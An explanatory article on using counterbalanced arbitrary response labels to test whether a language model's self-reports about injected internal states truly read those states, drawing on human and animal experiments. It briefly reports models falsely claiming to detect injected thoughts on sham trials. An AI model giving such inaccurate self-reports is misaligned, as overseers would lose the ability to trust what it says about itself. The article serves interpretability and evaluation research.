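# Counterbalanced arbitrary response mappings as controls in language model self-report studies

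## Why a correct self-report may not come from reading an internal state

Counterbalanced arbitrary response mappings are an experimental control for studies in which a language model answers questions about itself. The experimenter assigns each possible internal state an answer with no natural connection to it, such as X for one state and Y for another, and uses each pairing equally often. Researchers borrowed this method from experiments on people and animals.

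A self-report is a model's statement or coded answer about its own internal state. Reliable self-reports would let people ask a system about its goals or uncertainty instead of reconstructing them from its inner workings. But a self-report can be correct for reasons that have little to do with the state it describes, in which case people shouldn't rely on it the next time. The control addresses this problem. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) imagine a model whose training made it seek risks and also gave it a stored belief that it seeks risks. If the risk-seeking were removed but the belief remained, the model would still report that it seeks risks.

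### Activations, output probabilities and concept injection

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. For a model to answer "yes", that token only needs to be probable enough for the program to pick it.

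The model computes these output probabilities from the text through intermediate numbers called activations. OLMo 3 32B, the openly published model studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), has 64 layers and holds 5,120 numbers for every token at each layer. Each layer reads the numbers it receives and adds to them, and the final layer's numbers determine the output probabilities. An internal state is a property of these activations rather than of the text.

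Concept injection, which also goes by the name of steering, changes the activations while the text stays the same. Suppose an experimenter wants to inject "ocean". The usual recipe is to give the model the request "Tell me about oceans", record the activations just before the reply begins, and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words in it. The remainder is a vector, a list of numbers that stands roughly for what is peculiar to oceans. Later, while the model works on a text that never mentions the sea, the experimenter adds this vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

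h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the ocean vector and α sets the strength. The method is appealing because the experimenter knows what was put in, so there is a right answer to the question of what the model is "thinking" about. In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows the right answer.

Injecting a concept vector can greatly change a model's output probabilities. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example with two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, and the word "lightning", which does not appear in the prompt. The evaluator starts the model's reply with a sentence claiming to detect an injected thought, followed by "The thought is about the word", and checks how highly the model ranks "lightning" as the next token. Without injection, "lightning" ranks 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. With the lightning vector added at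 high strength, it ranks first in both. Because the evaluator supplied the claim of detection, the example shows only how injection affects the naming of the concept.

### Lindsey's experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a prompt in which an interpretability researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that he will do so on half of the trials and use the rest as controls. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if the model does, what the thought is about.

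Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, among them dust, denim, algorithms and oceans. He started injecting the vector just before the words "Trial 1" and continued while the model wrote its answer. He tried four strengths and a range of layers on nine Claude models, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before or while naming it.

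The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of injected trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way up. On 100 sham trials, which were identical but had no injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far below 20%. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, did claim to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and also found no false positives.

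Suppose the experimenter injects "ocean", asks the model whether it notices an injected thought, and the model answers "yes, ocean". If the sham trials produce no such answers, the injection must have caused this one, but the result doesn't show how.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
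- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: before or while it reports, the model internally registers a fact about its own state ("there is a thought about the ocean here"), and the report derives from that.

Lindsey motivates the last of these with a case much like the ocean one. A researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates whatever drives it to say "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", a natural response to the question, and the stimulation may then make it produce "love" as the next word. The sentence is true, but no recognition took place inside the model before it produced the word. Lindsey says his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this criterion.

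Lindsey thinks the "love" case fails the metacognitive criterion, while Morris and Plunkett think it fails earlier, at the grounding criterion. They argue that an intervention can cause an accurate report through a path that bypasses the internal state, which they call causal bypassing. Under either diagnosis, we can't tell from the transcript which path the influence took, because it looks the same in both cases.

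### Four routes to "yes, ocean"

A model may give a correct self-report because it reads the internal state. One part of the computation detects that the activations do not fit the conversation, another identifies their subject, and the answer expresses the result. Lindsey's guess at the simplest such mechanism is an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. He also supposes that the model needs this extra step to answer "yes" but not to say "ocean". Once a model has said that it detects a thought, it will talk about the injected concept, as steered models generally do.

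A correct self-report may instead come from word association, where the internal state directly makes particular output words more likely. Sridharan gives the example, in *Introspection or entropy?*, of a crude text predictor with the weight of "bunnies" turned up. It would complete "I am thinking about" with "bunnies", but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge. Similarly, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that if one adds a bread direction at a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model can output "bread".

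A model can also infer the answer from the visible text, including text it has just written. In one of Lindsey's transcripts, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model denies detecting anything, begins to describe its normal mental state, writes "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarks that this is odd, and only then reports an injected thought. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a milder case. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature, which governs how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting it answered correctly, and gave as its reason that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection. It does not meet Lindsey's internality criterion, which is the more useful standard here, because anyone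 with the transcript could have drawn the same inference. The model had no privileged access, that is, no information about the state beyond what the visible text reveals. An experimenter's prompt can also leak the answer, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues about a different kind of self-report test.

A self-report can also be correct out of habit. A model that always answers "yes" will be right on every injected trial. Macar and colleagues found something close to this in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. It claimed to detect a thought on 42% of sham trials and about 40% of injected ones. A model can also name the same concept out of habit. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. If "apple" had been the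 injected concept on those trials, the habitual answer would have looked like a correct self-report.

Lindsey's design deals well with two of these alternative explanations. Sham trials expose a habit of saying "yes", and requiring "yes" to come before "ocean" excludes a model that first says the word and then reads it back. Neither check rules out word association. Sham trials have no injected vector to push the model's answer, and on injected trials the push begins before the first word of the answer.

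### The injection could have favoured both words

There is little dispute that the "ocean" vector can make the model say "ocean" without the model first detecting the vector. The vector comes from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about oceans, and in Lindsey's main experiment it is still present when the model names a concept. In one failed trial, the model said "ocean" without reporting an injected thought: it denied detecting any thought, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

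An injected vector's direct push toward its own word explains more of the correct naming in some models than in others. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into six models that take both images and text, and compared a question about injected thoughts with a request for the first word that comes to mind. Gemma 3 27B named the concept on 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and on 3% when asked for the first word. Qwen3.5-4B named it on under 1% and 21% of trials, respectively. The Gemma result counts against the vector producing its word regardless of the question. It does not exclude a push that works only with suitable prompts, and a question about injected thoughts may be more suitable than a request for any word.

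Morris and Plunkett at first held that the "yes" answer in the detection half of Lindsey's experiment escapes their objection, because an ocean vector has nothing to do with agreement or with the idea of someone tampering with a neural network. They added a correction after a comment from the philosopher Derek Shiller. Shiller's *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that the vector may carry more than a bare concept. Since it comes from a moment when the model was getting ready to discuss oceans, it may work as an impulse to bring oceans into the conversation soon. Language models do plan ahead to some extent, and if the model is asked whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about, saying "yes" is the natural way to bring up oceans. Shiller compares the procedure to asking people whether they feel pain, pinching them, and counting "ouch" as an affirmative answer.

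Lindsey tested a version of the lead-in explanation. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so a model inclined to mention the injected concept could do so after "no" as well as after "yes". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. This is decent evidence against the lead-in explanation, as Shiller said in the discussion under Morris and Plunkett's post, while holding that some subtler bypass could remain. Injection might also make models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey's controls and Sridharan's measurements in open models give conflicting evidence on this.

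Macar and colleagues studied the same problem by changing the model's activations. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, and then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. If "yes" came from a single direction in the activations, a vector and its opposite could not both produce it, since one of them would push away from "yes". In 23% of the pairs, both versions led the model to report a thought. They conclude that a push toward affirmative answers may contribute to detection but cannot fully explain it. The result supports this conclusion but doesn't show how large the contribution is on any given trial.

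Each of these controls addresses one way the injection could push the model towards the correct answer, and a sceptic can usually think of another. The problem remains as long as the correct answer consists of words that the injection might make more likely without the model reading its internal state. The proposed remedy is to have the model answer with arbitrary labels, an approach that Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, models on how researchers test animals. For instance, the model might answer X if someone has altered its activations and Y if nobody has. The experimenter then swaps the meanings of the labels on half of the trials and checks whether the model's answers swap too.

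## How swapping the labels separates the explanations

If half of the trials under each meaning of X and Y have an injection and the rest are sham trials, the experiment has four conditions. The explanations for a correct self-report predict different patterns of answers across these conditions, and simple arithmetic on the model's output probabilities distinguishes several of the explanations.

The arithmetic uses the label margin, the log-probability of one label minus that of the other at the point of answering:

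L = log p(X) − log p(Y)

With natural logarithms, a margin of 1.5 makes X about four and a half times as likely as Y. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) turns two such log-probabilities into an answer probability by excluding every token except the two labels. For a margin L, the probability of X is then 1/(1 + e^−L), so a margin of 1.5 gives 82%.

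### Four influences on the margin

Let s be +1 on injected trials and −1 on sham trials. Let m be +1 when X means "altered" and −1 when Y does. The average margin in each condition is then

L = b0 + bw·s + bm·m + br·s·m

The equation has four coefficients for four conditions, so it fits any set of results exactly. We need assumptions about how the model works only when we interpret the coefficients.

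- b0 is a preference for X that depends on neither the state nor the mapping. If it is large enough, the model gives the same label on every trial, which is label lock.
- bw is a push from the state to a particular label, whatever the experimenter has assigned that label to mean. This is word association.
- bm is a preference for whichever label currently means "altered", on sham trials as much as on injected ones. It is a standing tendency to claim the state.
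- br is the part that follows the assigned meaning. X is correct when s·m is +1 and Y when it is −1, so a positive br always favours the correct label.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B shows why b0 and bm need separate terms. It reported detecting a thought about as often on sham trials as on injected ones. If that bias carried over to arbitrary labels, the model would answer X under one mapping and Y under the other. Its answers would follow the instructions perfectly but carry no information about its activations.

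### Half the sum and half the difference

Multiplying L by s·m gives the margin of the correct label over the incorrect one. Since s² and m² both equal 1, this is

C = br + bw·m + bm·s + b0·s·m

With equal numbers of injected and sham trials, the last two terms average to zero under each mapping. What remains is br + bw under the first mapping (C₁) and br − bw under the second (C₂). So

br = (C₁ + C₂)/2 and bw = (C₁ − C₂)/2

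*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the same calculation to a task unrelated to self-report. Each prompt contains a dozen labeled sentences and a new one for the model to label. The prompt appears once with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with those words swapped. Half the sum of the two margins reflects the effect of the examples, and half the difference reflects the effect of the label words' meanings. These two effects were about equal, so the margin with swapped labels was near zero.

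The calculation fails without sham trials. If s is always +1, half the sum gives br + bm and half the difference gives bw + b0. A model that claims on every trial that someone has altered it would then get every answer right under both mappings, so swapping the labels would not expose it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives such a model a discrimination score of zero, because it reports a change as often on sham trials as on real ones.

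### Four worked cases

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a program samples one of the two labels according to their probabilities. Coefficients not listed are zero.

| Influences on the margin | X means "altered" | Y means "altered" |
|---|---|---|
| br = 1.5 | 82% | 82% |
| bw = 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| b0 = 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| br = 1 and bw = 1 | 88% | 50% |

The first two rows are indistinguishable under the first mapping alone. Swapping the labels separates them because word association keeps pushing the model toward X after X has become the wrong answer. In the third row, the model is right 82% of the time when X is correct and 18% of the time when Y is correct, which averages to 50% under either mapping. A standing tendency to claim the state (bm = 1.5) would also give 50% accuracy under both mappings, but the model would be right on 82% of injected trials and 18% of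 sham trials.

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead. The correct-label margin is 2 under the first mapping and 0 under the second, so accuracy falls from 88% to chance. Half of the original margin followed the assigned meaning, and averaging the two margins recovers that half, but an experimenter might conclude from the drop in accuracy that the original success was all word association. If bw were 2.5 instead of 1, accuracy would be 97% under the first mapping and 18% under the second, well below chance, even though the component that follows the assigned meaning would be unchanged.

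Label lock can also hide a real component. With br = 1 and b0 = 4, sampled answers are correct 52% of the time across the two mappings. If the program always picks the more likely label, the model answers X on every trial and scores exactly 50%. The main reason to record the margins is that they still give br = 1. This matters in practice because forced choices often push probabilities close to 0 or 1. Kang gave Qwen3-4B 18 pairs of survey-style questions, and for 17 of them the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer at over half of the points measured.

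Margins have the opposite drawback, because a shift in the margin may never change an answer. If an experimenter finds a positive br with accuracy at chance, the output probabilities contain information about the state, but a person reading the model's answers would learn almost nothing about it.

Reporting the results for each mapping, and not only their average, also matters because the average can hide large differences between them. Kang measured how much the order of two questions affects the chance that a respondent's answers to them disagree. For one pair of questions, the difference between the two orders was −0.56 under one assignment of the letters and +0.92 under the other, which average to +0.18.

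### When injection makes the model affirm

Suppose an injection only makes the model more likely to affirm whatever a question proposes. The model would then say "yes" more often when the labels are ordinary. With arbitrary labels, it would favour whichever one stands for "altered", so the label it favours would change when the meanings are swapped.

If this push adds an amount a to the affirmative label's margin on injected trials only, it contributes a·m to L on those trials and zero on sham trials, which equals (a/2)·m + (a/2)·s·m. Half of the push goes into bm and half into br, and a model that had detected the injection could produce the same four margins. Better labels don't help, because the push acts on the meaning and the swap only changes the words.

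The experimenter therefore needs control questions that use the same injection, the same labels and both mappings, but whose right answers don't depend on the injection. If br is as large on these questions as on the detection question, the injection is making the model more likely to affirm in general. Subtracting the control br from the detection br isolates the report only if the injection increases the model's tendency to affirm both questions equally, so the choice of control question matters.

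Existing controls mostly use plain "yes" and "no". Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 20 such questions and also found almost no general tendency toward "yes". They then tried questions closer to the one about injected thoughts, where the correct answer was still clearly "no", and the models said "yes" far more often. This suggests that easy factual questions can miss a tendency toward "yes" on questions like the one being tested.

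Answers to different questions can shift by different amounts partly because they start from different probabilities of "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and measured the probability of "yes" for several types of question. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model might detect such injections, the probability of "yes" to the detection question rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the detection question did.

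The small shifts on obvious questions are weaker evidence than they look. If we treat the averages as coming from a single question, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 in the margin. The same increase would raise a question that starts at 0.001% to only 0.08%. A push strong enough to explain the whole detection result could therefore have almost no visible effect on those controls. It would be better to compare margins, or to choose control questions on which the model is about as uncertain as it is on the detection question.

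*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the margins for the detection question and the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" across several layers and injection strengths in Llama 3.1 8B. The control margin averaged about zero, and the paper concludes that "yes" answers to the detection question reflect real sensitivity to the injection. But the two margins had a correlation of 0.999, which is what a general push toward "yes" would produce. The control margin could also average near zero if it rose at some settings and fell at others. This control therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

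A closer control keeps the same answer options and changes only whose state the model judges. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added emotion vectors such as pain and sadness to a model's activations and asked it to choose among five descriptions of what had changed. In the control, the same steered model used the same five options to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. If steering toward sadness makes the model call everything sad, it should do so in both cases. For pain, the self-report exceeded the judgement of the passage by at most 2.2 percentage points. For sadness and fear, the excess was 2 to 30 points in 6 of 20 comparisons. The control measures how much steering affects any judgement of emotion, but it does not separate br from bw because the options were ordinary words whose order Ferrara shuffled. Running it with arbitrary labels under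 both mappings would also separate br from bw.

### Choosing the labels

The simplest variant keeps "yes" and "no" but reverses their meaning, so that the model must answer "no" if it has detected something. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar reversal in a test of whether models keep track of boxes and keys, where the instructions state that "False" means a box has been opened. In self-report studies, familiar words make bw hard to interpret. A model might detect the injection, ignore the odd instruction and answer "yes" under both mappings. That answer would count as word association, even though the model had read its state and expressed it in the usual way.

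Neutral letters largely avoid this ambiguity, because a letter such as X has no ordinary connection with tampering. Kang used A and B under both assignments, showed the current meanings in every user turn so the model did not have to remember them, and converted the answers back to their meanings before combining the two sets. Models may still prefer one letter to the other, but counterbalancing moves that preference into b0.

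Invented words are more neutral labels than letters, since even A can suggest the first option or the best grade. Gao and Gao used pairs such as "foo" and "bar", or "zorp" and "quil". *Beyond Surface Alignment* generates new symbols for every test case, so no accidental association with one symbol can affect all the results. But some invented words, including "zorp", take up more than one token, so the experimenter has to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

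The experimenter can let the model learn the mapping from examples instead of stating it, and can reverse it by swapping the labels in every example. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes experiments in which a classifier sorts a model's activations into two groups, the prompt shows texts with their group labels, and the model must predict the label of a new text. This allows tests of states that nobody has a word for. But the model has to learn the mapping before it can report anything, so failing to learn it looks like being unable to report. In Gao and Gao's sentence task, models found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. The examples may also teach the model to sort texts by some visible property, such as length. Answers based on that property would follow the swap and be included in br.

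Lucky guesses are rarer with more than two labels. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a vector at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked the model for the label of the affected position. The labels were digits, letters or number words, in their usual order or shuffled. Guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10% of the time. Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 84% of injected trials with ordered digits and 62% with shuffled digits. With number words, it succeeded on 82% when they were ordered and 39% when they were shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of the three models tested, 27% with shuffled number words. A fixed link between positions and labels can't explain these scores, although the drops suggest that the familiar order helped.

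However, the permutation covers only the position labels. "None" was always the correct answer on sham trials, which had no injection. Llama gave that answer on 13% of sham trials with shuffled digits, down from 70% with ordered digits. The design therefore gives good evidence about which position the model picks but much weaker evidence about whether it detects a change at all.

Full counterbalancing also becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Ten labels have more than 3.6 million possible assignments. Ten of these are enough to pair each label with each position once, for example by shifting every label one place each time, but a few random shuffles are not. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had the model pick the injected concept's number from a list of nine concepts, and averaged over five shuffled orders. No concept can occupy all nine places in five orders, so averaging may not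 fully remove a preference for particular numbers.

### Revealing the mapping after the state

The experimenter can also choose whether the label mapping comes before or after the injection. If it comes before, the activations that receive the vector already depend on the mapping, and the vector may interact with it. Putting the mapping after the injection prevents this. A left-to-right model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, and stores the results that later tokens need. Later tokens use these results but don't change them, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls causal prefix invariance.

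The experimenter can inject the vector, stop injecting, and only then reveal whether X or Y means "altered". The stored activations are then identical under both mappings, so any direct push toward X they contain is also identical and can't contribute to br. Whatever makes the answer follow the mapping must happen after the model has read the mapping. The experimenter can still ask the question early and hold back only the labels. Animal researchers have used late rule cues for the same purpose.

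Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come close to this design. They injected the vector only while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it before presenting the question and the numbered list. A "death" vector could not have favoured the number 4 in advance, because no number stood for death yet. With the most favourable prompt, their readout identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". They got these figures by converting the activations at layer 62 of 64 into word probabilities, and the signal weakened before the final output. The list also contained the concept words, so a stored trace of "death" might match the word "death" in the list and bring up the number beside it.

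The state can also arise without an injection. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions with a document in view, then asked whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). Before asking, they replaced the stored activations for the question and answer with those from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. Among runs that had given the expected answer and report before any editing, the new report matched the other run every time in all four models. Replacing or removing the stored activations for the document itself never changed the report.

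This is strong evidence that a state formed before the reporting question appears can determine what the model reports. But "context" and "knowledge" kept their ordinary meanings throughout, so the stored state may have directly made one of those words more likely. Replacing them with two neutral labels, and revealing the mapping only after exchanging the activations, would separate br from bw here too.

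## Arbitrary responses in experiments on people and animals

Psychologists had to separate what a subject reports from how it tends to respond decades before researchers began studying self-reports in language models. A right-handed person may press the right-hand key faster whatever the question, and a rat may press the left lever after an injection because the drug makes it turn left. Experimenters have controlled for this by swapping the meanings of the keys halfway through, assigning different animals different levers for the same answer, or revealing what each response means only after the subject has made a judgement. These methods all make the response arbitrary in some sense, but they rule out different explanations.

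### Why experimenters swap the keys

Some responses suit a stimulus better than others, which psychologists call stimulus–response compatibility. Paul Fitts and Charles Seeger showed this in *S–R Compatibility* (1953). People saw one of eight light signals and moved a stylus in one of eight directions as fast as they could. Fitts and Seeger tested all nine combinations of three kinds of signal panel and three kinds of response board. Each panel gave its best results with the board whose layout matched it, so no panel or board was best in every pairing.

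A year later, Fitts and Richard Deininger used the same equipment and changed only which signal went with which direction. People were fastest when the signal and the movement pointed the same way, slower when the mapping was a mirror image, and much slower when it was random. A mirror image goes against habit at least as much as a random mapping does, but a person can follow it with a single rule. The slowdown under an unfamiliar mapping therefore has two sources, the pull of the old habit and the difficulty of the new rule. Either or both could also explain the drop in accuracy that Zou and colleagues found when they shuffled a model's position labels.

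Making the assigned response arbitrary doesn't remove every bias toward one key. In 1967, J. Richard Simon and Alan Rudell played the words "left" and "right" into one ear and asked people to press the key that the word named. People were faster when the word arrived in the ear on the same side as the correct key, although the ear was irrelevant to the task. Simon later used high and low tones, whose pitch has no natural connection with left or right, and the ear still affected people's speed. Psychologists call this the Simon effect.

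The meaning of a stimulus can also favor one response over another. In *The Mental Representation of Parity and Number Magnitude* (1993), Stanislas Dehaene, Serge Bossini and Pascal Giraux asked people to press a left or right key to indicate whether a digit was odd or even. Each participant used each of the two key assignments for half of the experiment. The size of the number was irrelevant to the task, but people answered large numbers relatively faster with the right key and small numbers relatively faster with the left. Dehaene and his colleagues named this the SNARC effect, for spatial–numerical association of response codes.

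The reversal makes the measurement possible because it gives every digit a response time on each side. For a digit n, the experimenter can calculate

d(n) = RT_right(n) − RT_left(n)

where RT is the average response time. Suppose a participant takes 500 milliseconds to answer 8 with the right key and 520 with the left, and takes 515 to answer 1 with the right key and 500 with the left. Then d(8) is −20 and d(1) is +15. If the person's right hand were 10 milliseconds faster on everything, both values would fall by 10 and the gap between them would stay at 35. A digit that is hard to classify slows both hands, so its difficulty cancels too. Without the reversal, 8 would have a response time on only one side, and a fast answer to it could reflect the digit, the hand or the association.

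Dehaene and colleagues then varied the range of digits and the position of the hands to test what the association depended on. When the digits ran from 0 to 5, people answered 4 and 5 relatively faster on the right. When the digits ran from 4 to 9, they answered 4 and 5 relatively faster on the left, so the effect depends on whether a number is large for the set. When people crossed their hands, they still answered large numbers relatively faster with the key on the right, which they now pressed with the left hand, so the association is with a side of space rather than a hand.

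People in these experiments nearly always gave the correct answer under both assignments. Their answers followed the mapping while an association also influenced their responses, as in the last of the four worked cases above, where br and bw are both positive. Percent correct would have shown almost no sign of the association, but response times revealed it, for the same reason that label margins are more informative than a model's final answers.

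### Measuring an association by the cost of reversing it

The Implicit Association Test measures how much people slow down when a response mapping is reversed. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998). In one version, people use two keys to sort names of flowers and insects, and the same two keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. At first, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words. Then flowers and insects trade keys. Most people become slower, and the slowdown is the test's measure of how much more strongly they associate pleasantness with flowers than with insects.

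Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji later proposed a standard score:

D = (mean time for one pairing − mean time for the other) / standard deviation of all times under both

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow and variable responders from getting large scores merely because all their times are long. The test measures how much the association slows people down, on the assumption that they can follow both mappings. A self-report test instead measures whether the answers follow the mapping at all, and the association is a nuisance.

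Order effects are a known problem with the Implicit Association Test, and they are also relevant to label swaps in general. After practising one pairing, people have to unlearn it, which slows them down on the second pairing, whichever it is. Experimenters therefore give half of the participants one order and half the other. This balances the group average, but each person's score still includes the effect of the order they were given.

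A reversal can also make the task harder without any association of the kind the test is meant to measure. Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura argued in 2004 that people find the task easier when the two more noticeable categories share a key. If insects and unpleasant words both stand out, a person could sort by what stands out in the block where they share a key, and would lose that shortcut in the other block. Researchers still disagree about how much of the usual effect this explains, but it is a good reason not to treat every drop in performance after swapping labels as evidence of a direct link between a state and a word.

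### Drug states and levers

Rats can't follow verbal instructions, so experimenters have to teach them a mapping through reward. *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States* (Lubinski and Thompson, 1987) describes drug discrimination, the usual method for testing whether an animal can tell one bodily state from another. On some days a hungry animal receives a drug such as morphine, and only one of two levers delivers food. On other days it receives the liquid without the drug, usually saline, and only the other lever delivers food. Animals quickly learn to choose the lever that goes with the injection.

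The experimenter can then inject a different substance and see which lever the animal presses. If the training drug is known to act on a particular receptor, the animal's choice shows whether the new substance acts there too. Lubinski and Thompson report that these behavioural tests identify receptor types quickly and precisely, and that experiments on isolated tissue have confirmed the results.

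Experimenters commonly counterbalance the levers across animals, so that the left lever means "drug" for half the rats and "no drug" for the other half. This guards against a preference for one side, including one caused by the drug itself. Jerussi and Glick found in 1976 that amphetamine makes uninjured rats turn in circles, and that individual rats have a preferred direction. Such a drug could make a rat favor one lever before the rat has learned anything about that lever.

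Counterbalancing also helps when rats can choose the correct lever from cues that have little to do with the drug. In 1981, Extance and Goudie reported that rats could choose a lever using smells left in the test chamber by the previous rat. If every rat tested that day had received the drug and had the same drug lever, the smell would indicate the correct lever. Varying the drug lever from rat to rat makes the smell unreliable, provided the experimenter also varies the order of testing.

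But counterbalancing across animals doesn't separate a report from an association, because each rat only ever learns one mapping. Take the equation for the label margin from the last section and apply it to levers. Let L be the strength of a rat's tendency toward the left lever, let s be +1 after the drug and −1 after saline, and let m be +1 for rats whose drug lever is on the left and −1 for the others. Training a rat in the first group builds a link of strength a from the drug state to the left lever, so bw = a. Training a rat in the second group builds an equally strong link to the right lever, so bw = −a. The correct-response margin, averaged over drug and saline days, is br + bw·m, which gives:

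- drug lever on the left: br + a
- drug lever on the right: br − (−a) = br + a

Half their sum is br + a, and half their difference is zero. An experimenter who applied the single-model formulas to the two groups would find no association, even if the whole performance consisted of learned associations. The formulas are valid only when the same subject, with the same coefficients, responds under both mappings.

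Whether this matters depends on the question. A pharmacologist wants to know whether the rat can detect the drug, and a learned link between the drug state and a lever is enough to show that. The link doesn't show that the rat could express the same information in another way if the experimenter reassigned the levers.

### How people learn words for private events

Drug discrimination also bears on how people learn to name their own bodily states, a problem the psychologist B. F. Skinner discussed in *The operational analysis of psychological terms* (1945). A parent teaching a child the word "red" can see the same object and correct the child, but the parent can't feel the child's toothache. In the essay's later reprint, the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, Skinner asks how anyone can teach the word "toothache" correctly when only the child feels it.

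Skinner answers that other people rely on something public that accompanies the private event, such as a swollen jaw or a child holding its cheek. The child's word can then come under the control of the pain, even though the parent responded to the jaw. Skinner compares this to a blind man learning the names of objects on a tray from a teacher who can see them. The man learns the right names by touch because what he feels nearly always agrees with what the teacher sees.

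People also extend words from public things to private ones that resemble them, as when someone describes a pain as sharp. Skinner thought that learning words in these ways explains why the vocabulary for private events has never become stable and uniform. If the public sign and the private event don't occur together, the teacher cannot tell that the learner has attached the word to the wrong event.

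This gives experimenters a reason to produce the private state themselves. An experimenter who injects an animal with cocaine can reward it according to the drug it received, without having to infer its state from its behaviour. Concept injection has the same advantage in language models. In both cases, though, the experimenter knows what they injected but not necessarily which of its effects the subject is responding to.

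### Pigeons that reported drug states with letters

Lubinski and Thompson modeled Skinner's account in five pigeons. They trained three of the birds to report their drug state by pecking one of three lettered keys: D ("depressant") after pentobarbital, N ("no drug") after saline, and a third letter, standing for "stimulant", after cocaine. A correct choice produced a flashing blue light, which the birds had learned to associate with both food and water. Training on the three keys took about seven months.

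The other two pigeons learned to match letters to letters. When D appeared, for instance, the correct response was to peck the key with the letter for pentobarbital. Lubinski and Thompson then put one bird of each kind in adjoining chambers with a transparent wall between them, and linked the two tasks into an exchange:

1. The matching bird pecked a key that the experimenters called "How do you feel?", which lit the letters in the other chamber.
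2. The drugged bird pecked a letter.
3. If the letter was correct, the matching bird's "Thank you" key lit up. Pecking it started the blue light for the drugged bird and displayed the chosen letter to the matching bird.
4. The matching bird pecked the corresponding drug letter and received grain. The drugged bird could get food or water, depending on which it had gone without.

Lubinski and Thompson counted only the first exchange of each session. This mattered because the drug didn't change within a session, so a bird that had found the right letter could keep pecking it. The drugged birds chose correctly on the first exchange in 114 of 120 sessions (95%), compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three keys.

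The researchers then gave the birds two drugs that hadn't been used in training, the stimulant d-amphetamine and the sedative chlordiazepoxide. The birds pecked the stimulant key after 11 of 12 amphetamine injections and the depressant key after all 12 chlordiazepoxide injections. In a later phase, the researchers tested birds that weren't hungry or thirsty, with only the blue light as a reward. The birds were right in 17 of 18 sessions, so hunger and thirst weren't necessary for the reports.

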